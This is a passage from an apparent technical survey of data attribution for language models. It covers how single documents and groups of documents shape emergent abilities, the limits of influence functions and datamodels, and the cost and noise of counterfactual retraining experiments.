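By contrast, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Performance began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. This held for accuracy and for two smoother measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score.

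Baherwani and colleagues provide an even clearer case. In their test of repeating a number sequence, the model predicts only one token, so errors cannot multiply across tokens. The probability of that token stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

The two sets of results are compatible if single runs jump and averages don't. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition. As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the mean and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The runs still fell into two clusters when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. Smooth benchmark curves average over many questions, and sometimes over several seeds, so they don't rule out sudden changes in one model's ability to do one thing. Averages aren't always smooth either. *Small-Scale Experiments*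 (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

### Was there a document that tipped it?

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears on whether an ability that appears suddenly in one run can be traced to a particular document. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds. They then trained each version on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and varied the share of MMLU data. At 5 percent, most versions scored near zero because they couldn't follow the answer format. At 10 percent, they split into a failing cluster and a successful one. Above 20 percent, all 80 performed at about the level of random guessing or better.

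More data of the right kind therefore changed the odds of success, but whether one particular example could change a run's outcome would still depend on the random seed.

Even within one run, the last document before the threshold should get no extra credit for being last. Suppose an ability appears after 1,000 similar documents, each of which moves the model equally far towards it. The 1,000th document takes the model to the threshold, but the first would have done so if the two had swapped places. Removing any one of the 1,000 would delay the ability by the same amount.

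The last document before the ability appears would deserve more credit if it contributed something the others lacked. To test this, a researcher could replace it with another document of the same kind and repeat the run from that step. If the ability still appears at the same time, the original document mattered only because of its position. It is more useful to measure how much sooner a document or group of documents makes the ability appear than to identify which document came last. This measure also varies more smoothly than whether the model has the ability at the end.

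### The same document at different times

Researchers usually compute influence at the final checkpoint, which may understate the effect a document had earlier in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from −0.5 to −0.01. A page full of repeated names could have strongly affected a model that was just learning to copy, yet have almost no gradient in the finished model. The proximal Bregman response function has the same limitation because it also starts from the finished model.

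Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that influence functions give two copies of a document the same score regardless of when the model trains on them. They instead estimate how the final loss would change if a document were deleted at the step where the model trained on it and every other batch stayed the same. Their method works backwards through the training run and stores a compressed vector for each document. Multiplying this vector by a test gradient gives the estimated effect.

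The calculation also shows how later documents reduce the effect of earlier ones. A page about quantum computing ends up with little influence if the model later trains on many similar pages, and with much more if it trains on only a few.

In a model with 410 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that average influence was high very briefly at the start of training, stayed low through a long middle period, and rose gradually towards the end. They then tested whether these periods mattered by choosing training batches whose gradients resembled those of held-out text. Choosing batches this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the brief opening period, less than 4 percent of the run, gave about half the benefit.

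These results concern loss on general text. An average over many kinds of text could easily hide a short period in the middle of training when certain documents matter for a particular ability. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, which Deng and colleagues found to be a major source of error for models trained with AdamW.

### Stagewise attribution

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured influence repeatedly during training. At each checkpoint, their method samples many slightly altered versions of the model and records whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together:

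influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

A negative value means that more weight on example i would lower the loss on example j. The formula can be used without an inverse Hessian or a finished model. The theory predicts that influence can peak, or even change sign, when a model moves from one way of solving a problem to another. During such a change, some of the altered versions use the old solution and others use the new one, and the effect is largest for examples on which the two solutions differ most.

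The researchers first tested this on a small network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern.

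They also removed "dog" for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt the learning of "cat" the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. A single score for the whole run would combine these opposite effects.

Lee and colleagues studied a language model with 14 million parameters, measuring how much tokens that complete a repeated pattern, such as the second B in A B … A B, influence one another. This influence grew from about training step 128 to about step 30,000, then declined. In a second model, which they saved every 100 steps, the influence rose sharply as induction heads formed. The heads began to form slightly before the rise, so the measure did not give advance warning of the transition.

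In the most direct test, the researchers trained a 3-million-parameter model for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, multiplied the loss on pattern-completing tokens by four for 500 steps. Every run used the same initial parameters and data order. Without any intervention, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

| Start of the 500-step period | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before step 2,000 | Later formation, or no stable heads |
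| Step 2,000 | Similar timing to the unaltered run |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Rapid formation, as early as step 5,000 |

Extra weight on the same kind of token thus helped or hindered the ability depending on when the model received it. However, the experiment used a very small model and only one set of initial parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of such abilities varies widely between seeds. The experiment also changed the weight of every pattern-completing token in a period, so its results are evidence about a kind of data, not about single documents.

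Lee and colleagues note a possible problem for methods such as SOURCE, which add up a document's effects over the whole run. If a document helps at one stage and hinders at another, the total may be close to zero. That total could accurately estimate the document's effect on the final model and still hide its part in forming the ability. Researchers can avoid this by scoring documents separately around the transition, as *MathaMAGICal* does for arithmetic, but they first have to find when the transition happened in that run.

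## Retraining as the test of a causal claim

An influence score is a prediction about a training run that nobody has carried out. Researchers can test this prediction by counterfactual retraining, in which they alter the corpus, train the model again and measure the ability. This is the most direct evidence of what a set of documents did, but the result depends on how the researchers altered the data, where the new run started, what they compared that run with, and how many times they repeated it.

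### Altering the data

Suppose researchers suspect that bilingual word lists are a source of few-shot translation. They could alter the corpus in any of these ways:

| Change | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the lists | Does the model need them, given the rest of the corpus? | The run gets shorter, or other text has to fill the gap |
| Replace them with other text | Do they help more than the replacement does? | The answer depends on the replacement |
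| Duplicate them | Would more lists strengthen the ability? | Extra copies may add little even if the first ones mattered |
| Mask their gradient | Does learning to predict the lists matter? | The lists can still serve as context for text that follows them |

Masking leaves the lists in their batches but excludes their tokens from the loss. Every other document keeps its place, and the run stays the same length.

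Deleting training data can also shorten the run, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. In its largest removal test on GPT2-small, *LoRIF* left out a quarter of the training blocks and made three passes over the rest, so these runs also had a quarter fewer training steps. Perplexity on the test passages rose by 13.1 when the removed blocks had the highest estimated influence, and fell by 4.2 when they had the lowest. Both figures include the effect of the shorter run, but the gap between them doesn't, because both sets of runs had the same length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead kept the number of steps fixed however much data they removed, so the network trained on the remaining examples more often.

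### A fair comparison

Removing a large amount of almost any text may make a model somewhat worse, so researchers also need runs without an equal amount of random text. If G is the suspected group and R is a random one, the quantity of interest is

v(D∖R) − v(D∖G)

averaged over seeds and over several choices of R. A positive value means that losing G hurts the ability more than losing random text does.

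R should match G in total tokens, because documents vary in length. It should also match how often the model trains on each document, because developers repeat some of their best material. Even then, the word lists differ from random text in both layout and vocabulary. They contain many French words, so a model trained without them may simply know less French. Further runs could leave out an equal amount of French prose with similar vocabulary. If translation gets worse by just as much in those runs, the list format did not cause the decline.

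### Starting from scratch or from a checkpoint

Retraining from scratch without the data tests whether the ability would have formed without it. Continuing from a saved checkpoint takes much less compute but tests a weaker claim. If the model trained on word lists before the checkpoint, their effect is already in its parameters. Continuing without the lists tests only whether the ability needs further reinforcement, and continuing with more of them tests only whether it can still improve. Neither experiment could show that the lists played no part in forming the ability.

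*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the difference matters. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on corpora filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They also applied circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles the internal states a model produces for harmful text, to a model trained on the full corpus. Both approaches lowered scores on questions about the topic. The researchers then trained the models a little more on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores didn't change, but the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off. Two models can therefore get similar scores even if one never learned the material and the other learned it but had it suppressed.

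Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the document appeared in training avoids the problem. For a single document, this works as well as training from scratch if the rest of the run keeps the same data in the same order. It helps much less with a common kind of text, which appears in the first few batches.

For some questions, retraining should start from a checkpoint. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on several versions of a Persian corpus, with different amounts of factual text removed. If the model can still give a removed fact in Persian, it probably carried the fact over from English. The experiment tests what passes from one stage of training to the next, so the first stage has to stay the same.

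### Noise between runs

Two training runs on the same data differ, often by more than removing one example would change the result. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on 25 corpora, using three seeds for each. For some corpora, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was as much as 2 percentage points on most tasks.

Training runs with similar average accuracy can also give different answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual questions settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four equally common options, two runs at that level give the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. Two of the ten runs at the largest size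 were also outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss. If one of those had been the only run without some document, a researcher could easily have blamed the missing document.

The quantity to estimate is therefore the expected leave-one-out effect, the average over seeds. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, and that researchers train k models on each version of the corpus with independent seeds. The standard error of the estimated effect is

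σ √(2/k)

The standard error shrinks with the square root of k, the number of runs on each version, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With σ at 2 points and three runs on each version, the standard error is 1.6 points. Reducing it to 0.4 points takes 48 runs on each version.

Pairing the runs can help a lot. In a paired design, both versions of the corpus share the same initial parameters and, as far as possible, the same batches. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

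σ √(2(1 − ρ)/k)

A correlation of 0.99 between paired runs cuts the error to a tenth of what it would be without pairing, so researchers need only a hundredth as many runs. Pairing doesn't change the expected effect. It helps only while the paired runs stay similar, and near the threshold for an ability, a very small change might make one run succeed and its partner fail.

### Evidence that single examples have measurable effects

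Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a network with about 34,000 parameters to predict the strength of concrete, removed single examples, and compared the retrained networks with predictions from unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but rose when they averaged over seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred, even though the seeds weren't paired. So the poor correlations that Basu and colleagues found for single examples may partly reflect noise in the retraining and not only errors in the influence estimates.

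For a language model, the best comparable evidence is the 2,550 GPT2-small runs in *LoRIF*. The researchers chose the 50 removed passages at random before computing any scores, so the result isn't limited to passages that looked influential. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and made the hardware's calculations repeatable. The average rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.40, with a 95 percent interval of 0.38 to 0.41. That interval accounts only for the choice of test passages, and a different 50 removals might have shifted the result further. An older attribution method reached 0.36 on the same runs, so the signal is less likely to be a quirk of one scoring formula.

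Each of those runs lasted only 384 steps. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of one passage over full, though small, pretraining runs. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on web text, with eight seeds for each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage of prose about a real subject, prose about an invented one, or random keyboard characters. In the fourth condition, they left the data unchanged.

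Fifty steps later, for both prose passages and all eight seeds, the model trained on the passage predicted it better than its unaltered twin did. Its loss was lower by an average of about 0.04 per token, equivalent to giving each token roughly 4 percent more probability. This advantage then decayed. On other text, the difference in loss was about 0.0004, too small to distinguish from zero.

Eight seeds were therefore enough to detect how training on one document changed the model's predictions of that document's words shortly afterwards. That effect is much easier to detect than one on a general ability in the finished model. The decay also does not prove that the passage contributed nothing lasting, since a document could help to form a general ability without the model retaining its wording.

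### What the test would cost for one document in billions

As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, on all 5.93 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 200 million times as many as one of the short GPT2-small runs. If the dollar cost scales with the number of parameters, the $2.75 million estimate for the larger, 32-billion-parameter model implies about $600,000 per run for the smaller one. Repeating the 2,550-run test would then cost about $1.5 billion.

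A retraining test of one Olmo 3 document would also almost certainly detect no effect. Each passage in the GPT2-small test was one of 1,024, while each Olmo 3 document is one of 3.87 billion, a share about 3.8 million times smaller. If a document's effect shrinks in proportion to its share and the noise between seeds stays the same, measuring the effect equally well requires increasing the number of seeds by a factor of 3.8 million squared, from 50 to about 700 trillion. Even if better pairing made the noise a thousand times smaller, the test would still need 700 million seeds.

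These assumptions are crude, and a rare document could matter far more than its share of the corpus suggests. But no plausible correction would make the experiment practical for an average document. Researchers would have to remove about 3.8 million Olmo 3 documents to match the share of the corpus that one passage made up in the GPT2-small test. At this scale, retraining can test claims about kinds of text but not about typical single documents.

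### Open models as test beds

A retraining test needs the original corpus, the training code and preferably the order of the data, but most developers of leading models don't publish these. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters for research on training and scale. Each model was trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a public English corpus of about 300 billion tokens. The data order is public, as are 154 checkpoints for each model.

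These records let researchers study an early ability without repeating a whole run. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size they studied began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000. Researchers could therefore train on an altered corpus and stop at the step by which the heads had formed in the unaltered runs, using less than 2 percent of the full training. This would show whether the change delayed the heads, but not whether the model would have caught up later.

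The PolyPythias extension adds nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers can use these runs to estimate the noise in a planned experiment before training anything themselves. The software shuffles documents before packing them into blocks of 2,049 tokens, so each seed has the same documents but different blocks. Averaging an attribution score over these seeds therefore makes sense for a document but not for a block.

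The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models offer similar records at larger sizes. The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools that show which text the model trained on at each step. Its corpus, *Dolma* (2024), has three trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers, code, books, social media and encyclopaedias. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended the releases to 32 billion parameters, with thousands of checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* added the data and checkpoints from every later stage of training. A researcher can look up when a model trained on a document and restart training from the last checkpoint before that point. The remaining obstacle is the computation required, so most retraining uses much smaller models.

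### Several experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute needed by making ten changes to the data in one training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens and compared the result with the original model. They also trained models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters. The changes affected 1.8 percent of the data. In one experiment, they added benchmark questions with their answers. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

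This works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this by continuing training from existing checkpoints, which takes less compute, and found negligible interactions. The same check did detect dependencies between some benchmarks, so it can find interactions.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, randomised the data within each run. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair used ordinary web text. The other used the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Comparing items with different numbers of copies shows how repetition affects memorisation, even within a single model. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was part of a larger corpus. The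 researchers also trained six further models and found that text inserted only early in training could be forgotten.

These savings depend on each change having its own outcome. A model can memorise one biography and not another, so a single run provides many separate measurements. But a model has only one score on a given test of few-shot learning, and the whole corpus contributes to it. Randomising thousands of documents within one run can't separate their effects on that ability, so researchers need many models trained on different data.

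### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models are more useful if large models respond to data in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different training sets. Six of these sets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four came from automatic selection methods. For each of six test sets, they compared the losses of small and large models across the ten training sets.

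The losses were generally highly correlated, even between models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although training the smaller model took 175 times less compute. The 40-million-parameter models were less reliable on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. On two other tasks, small models predicted the large model's losses well even though their accuracy was no better than guessing. This is encouraging for studying emergent abilities, because a small model may respond to useful data before it can do the task.

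Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small experiments can show which training corpus is better. They trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. In about 80 percent of comparisons between two corpora, the one that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Reliability varied a lot between tasks. For one set of easy science questions, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the compute gave useful predictions, but for a set of yes-or-no questions only the largest models did.

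Both studies compare whole corpora, which differ far more than two versions of one corpus with and without a small group of documents, so small and large models that agree about corpora may not agree about a small group of documents. Grosse and colleagues looked at individual training sequences and found that, for one response, the most influential sequence in a smaller model shared only words with the response, while the most influential one in a much larger model shared its theme. An ability that appears only above the sizes tested could also depend on text that smaller models can't use. Small models are therefore useful for narrowing down hypotheses about kinds of text, but a claim about a large model's ability still needs at least one test near that model's size.

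### Filtered corpora at billions of parameters

Some of the 25 corpora in *DataDecide* are versions of Dolma without computer code, without both code and mathematics, or without Reddit, so the study includes billion-parameter models trained from scratch without whole sources. *Deep Ignorance* trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Its stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models to keep the amount of training equal.

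They also made a more careful comparison for the final stage of training. For one model, they ran a classifier on the documents that the word list had flagged, removed those it classified as being on the unwanted topic, and replaced them with flagged documents that had passed the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text similar, so a loss of knowledge would be harder to attribute to a general shortage of scientific text.

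The choice of test also mattered, because always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent on the original multiple-choice benchmark, nearly twice the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model doesn't see the options together, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. These models' scores on unrelated tests showed no apparent overall decline.

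This is strong evidence that the removed text, as a group, supplied the knowledge. It doesn't identify which documents mattered, and the filter also removed many harmless ones. Further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic did not fully restore the knowledge, so the rest of the corpus was a poor substitute for the removed text.

The filtered models had lost knowledge of the topic but could still answer questions about it when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Removing a topic from the training data can therefore leave an ability like in-context learning largely intact. To test where that ability comes from, researchers need to filter the data by the structure of the text instead of its subject.

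## Why effects of single documents do not add up to the effect of a group

Retraining a large model to test every suspected group of documents would take too much compute, so researchers usually estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' influence scores. That sum can be badly wrong because the documents interact or because the individual scores are inaccurate.

### Additive by construction

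For a group S, the influence formula predicts that removing the whole group changes the behaviour f by

(1/n) Σ ∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*), summed over every i in S

Each term involves one example and does not depend on which others are removed with it. The predicted effect of a group is therefore always the sum of its members' predicted effects.

The true effects of removing single documents do not generally add up to the effect of removing the group. For example, a one-parameter model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 predicts 3. Removing the 3 leaves the mean unchanged, and removing the 6 lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 1.5, because once the 6 is gone, the 3 is above the mean of the remaining numbers. The influence formula predicts changes of 0 and −0.75 for the single removals, which add up to −0.75 for the pair, half the true change.

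### Groups in simple models

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured this error in logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the examples. To make the test hard, they mostly grouped similar examples, such as members of one cluster or examples with high influence on the same test case.

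The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and measured effects. They were much less accurate about the size of the effects, which they usually underestimated, and the error was sometimes large.

A result about identical copies of one example helps to explain this. Koh and colleagues showed that the effect of removing all the copies on a prediction is approximately

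predicted effect / (1 − h)

where h is the share of the loss's curvature in the relevant direction that comes from the copies themselves. If they supply half of it, the true effect is twice the prediction. If they supply 99 percent, it is a hundred times the prediction. When plenty of other data constrains the model in the same direction, h is small and the sum is nearly right. The sum is therefore most misleading for a group that the rest of the data can't replace, which is the kind of group that someone tracing an ability most wants to find.

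Because h varies between groups, even the predicted ranking of groups can be wrong. The researchers constructed artificial data on which it was, and on which some predictions had the wrong sign. They could not fully explain why the predictions were so much better on real data. In a language task, they grouped examples by the crowdworker who wrote them, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, so paying workers by volume would have reflected their contributions poorly. The researchers left open whether any of this holds for neural networks.

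### Two second-order corrections

The usual estimate makes two linear approximations, one of how far the parameters move when the group is removed and one of how the behaviour f responds to that movement. Researchers have tried to correct each one.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, corrected the movement of the parameters. They kept the total weight of the data constant, so the remaining examples gain weight as the group loses it. If the group is a fraction p of the data, this multiplies the estimated movement by 1/(1 − p). They then added a second-order term, which is the first-order movement multiplied by

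p/(1 − p) · (I − H⁻¹H_S)

where H_S is the average curvature of the loss on the group. The term is zero if the group has the same curvature as the data as a whole. Otherwise it contains interactions between pairs, because the curvature from one example affects how far another example's gradient moves the parameters.

In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40 percent in almost every case where random groups made up over 36 percent of the data. It also helped with smaller groups drawn from a single class. But in a small neural network, the original and corrected estimates were both too low, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

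Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, left the parameter estimate alone and corrected the response of f. If the parameters move by δ, a second-order expansion gives

f(w* + δ) − f(w*) ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ

where H_f is the Hessian of f. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ for the movement associated with example i. The first-order estimate of the total movement is δ = (1/n) Σ uᵢ, and substituting it gives

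predicted effect = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σₐ Σ_b uₐᵀ H_f u_b

The first part is the sum of the examples' individual influences. The second part covers every pair of examples a and b in the group. It also pairs each example with itself, which corrects the estimate of that example's own effect.

The two corrections address different errors, as the four-number example shows. Let f be the squared error on a new number, 5, and remove both the 3 and the 6:

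| Estimate | Predicted rise in loss on the 5 |
|---|---|
| Sum of single influences | 3.00 |
| Corrected parameter movement (Basu and colleagues) | 6.00 |
| Corrected response of f (Heo and colleagues) | 3.56 |
| Both corrections | 8.25 |
| Retraining | 8.25 |

The 3 has a gradient of zero at the original mean, so the pairwise term for the 3 and the 6 is zero. The two do interact through how the parameter moves, but only the other correction captures this. Using both corrections gives the exact answer here because every loss in the example is quadratic, which is not true of a neural network's loss.

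### The sign of the pairwise term

Suppose f is a test loss that curves upwards around the trained parameters. Two near-duplicates move the parameters in almost the same direction, so uₐᵀH_f u_b is positive, and removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate estimates. Adding examples instead of removing them flips the sign of the first-order part but not the pairwise part, so adding both near-duplicates lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate estimates. Both results are expected when examples are redundant.

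For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derived an exact form of the term:

uₐᵀ H_f u_b = (σₐ − yₐ)(σ_b − y_b) · ⟨xₐ, x_b⟩

Here y is the label, 0 or 1, σ is the probability the model gives to label 1, and the last factor measures how similar the two inputs are. Suppose the inputs are similar and the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.6 for both. If both labels are 1, the first two factors multiply to (−0.4)(−0.4) = 0.16. If one label is 1 and the other is 0, they multiply to (−0.4)(0.6) = −0.24. Similar examples with different labels are therefore complementary, since together they mark the boundary between the classes.

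The researchers extended the result to deep classifiers with many classes. Next-token prediction is this kind of classification, with one class for each token. By this measure, two passages that begin alike would tend to be complementary if they continue differently and redundant if they continue in the same way.

### Tests of the pairwise estimator

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network. In most cases they used 50 groups of 400 training examples, each made up of a random example and the examples with the most similar model outputs. The pairwise estimator had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the first-order sum. Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues either made little difference or lowered the correlation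 substantially. A likely reason is that a neural network's parameters may not change smoothly as a group is given less weight, which can make a second-order expansion of their path unstable.

The researchers then used the estimator to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. From about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses, they selected 5 percent for each of seven target tasks. Their procedure adds one example at a time and penalises candidates that resemble those it has already chosen.

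| Selection method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest single influence | 19.4 | 57.3 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.7 | 66.9 |

The pairwise method did better than every other method on five of the seven tasks. On GSM8K, two methods that looked for text similar to the target task did better than the pairwise method, scoring about 58. Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores gave poor results. That method differed from the pairwise method only in lacking the pairwise term, which suggests that the missing term explains the gap. In a smaller experiment with images, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, so the selection left out much of what the model needed.

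The evidence for Llama is indirect. It shows that accounting for overlap helps to choose fine-tuning data, but the researchers did not remove groups of documents from the model's original training data and compare the results with the estimates.

### Larger groups and larger changes

The estimator has no term for interactions among three or more examples. It predicts that removing k identical documents has an effect of ak + bk², which is a parabola. In the corpus of ten interchangeable documents, the true effect stays at zero for the first six removals and jumps at the seventh, which no parabola can do.

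Adding cubic and higher terms wouldn't necessarily help, because they also describe the area around the finished model. A new training run without a whole kind of text could reach a different solution, such as one without induction heads, and the slope and curvature around the old solution may contain no information about it.

### Learning the effects from many training runs

Datamodels avoid local expansions altogether. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained large numbers of image classifiers on random subsets of a training set and recorded how each one handled a given test image. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the result from the list of training images in the subset:

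predicted result = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over every i in the subset

The weight θᵢ is the estimated contribution of training image i. The weights come from a form of regression that sets most of them to zero. The regression predicts the margin between the score of the right class and that of the highest-scoring wrong one.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, 300,000 networks were each trained on a random half of the data, which took about 17 seconds per network. On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset.

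The formula also predicted the effects of deliberate removals well. The researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, selected by several methods as likely to matter for a particular test image, and the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96. For about half of the test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer selected training images, at most 0.5 percent of the data, was enough to make the average network misclassify the test image.

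The weights depend on the size of the subsets, so these results do not establish that training examples hardly interact. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains most of the data, every network is trained on enough similar planes, and its output for the photograph barely varies. Each plane then gets almost no weight, even though the planes matter greatly as a group. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the planes, so the regression can detect the planes' joint effect and divide it among them. For an unusual image that depends on two or three training examples, large subsets work better.

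### Good predictions at one subset size

The two-document corpus, where either document is enough to produce the ability, shows why a good linear fit doesn't rule out interactions. Suppose each training run includes each document independently with probability p. The best linear formula then gives each document a weight of 1 − p, the probability that the other is missing.

| Inclusion probability p | Weight of each document | Correlation of prediction with result | Sum of the two weights |
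|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.2 |

Removing both documents from the full corpus always lowers the score by exactly 1, and their interaction is always −1. At p = 0.1, the linear formula is nearly perfect because the model rarely trains on both documents. But it predicts that removing one document from the full corpus would lower the score by 0.9, when the true drop is 0.

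Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved the general result. For a fixed p, they wrote the outcome of training as a sum with one term for every possible set of documents:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · Π (xᵢ − μ)/σ, with the product over every i in S

Here xᵢ is 1 if the run includes document i and −1 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of xᵢ. This is a kind of Fourier series, with sets of documents in place of frequencies. The terms are uncorrelated, so the best linear formula drops the terms for sets of two or more documents. Its weights are 2c_i/σ, the average effect of adding each document to a random subset. Its mean squared error is the sum of c_S² over the dropped sets.

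A small error therefore means interactions contribute little to the differences among random subsets at that value of p. μ, σ and all the coefficients can change at another value of p. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they expect trained networks to change little when the amount of data changes modestly.

They also showed that the gap between a group's effect and the sum of its members' effects can grow exponentially with the size of the group. Suppose an ability needs more than 20 of 40 relevant documents, and each training run includes each document with probability 0.75. Adding one document changes the result only if exactly 20 of the other 39 are present, which happens in about 1 run in 1,300. The individual effects of 20 documents add up to 0.016, but removing those 20 together nearly always destroys the ability, so their effect as a group is about 60 times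 the sum. If all the document counts are doubled, the group's effect is about 14,000 times the sum.

Changing the scale of measurement can make such an interaction disappear. Suppose two documents each raise the log-odds of a right answer by 2, from a starting point of −3. Their effects add exactly in log-odds, but the probability of a right answer rises from 0.05 with neither document to 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both. In probability, then, the documents are complementary, with an interaction of 0.24. Ilyas and colleagues measured margins, which behave much like log-odds, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this choice helped the linear formula work so well.

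The same paper describes a way to estimate the error of the best linear formula without fitting it. Researchers train models on pairs of subsets that overlap to different degrees and measure how similar the results are. The number of runs needed does not grow with the number of documents, so the method suits a large corpus. In a test on 1,000 images, linear prediction worked well for most but much worse for those near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. If language models behave similarly, additive scores will be least reliable when a model is about to acquire an ability.

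### When repetition hides the source

Low scores for redundant documents can reflect either a real lack of individual effect or a fault in the method. To study such faults, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, each fact was the constant output of a made-up function. In the other, each fact was a rule for sending objects to one of two queues, for example according to whether a suitcase is torn.

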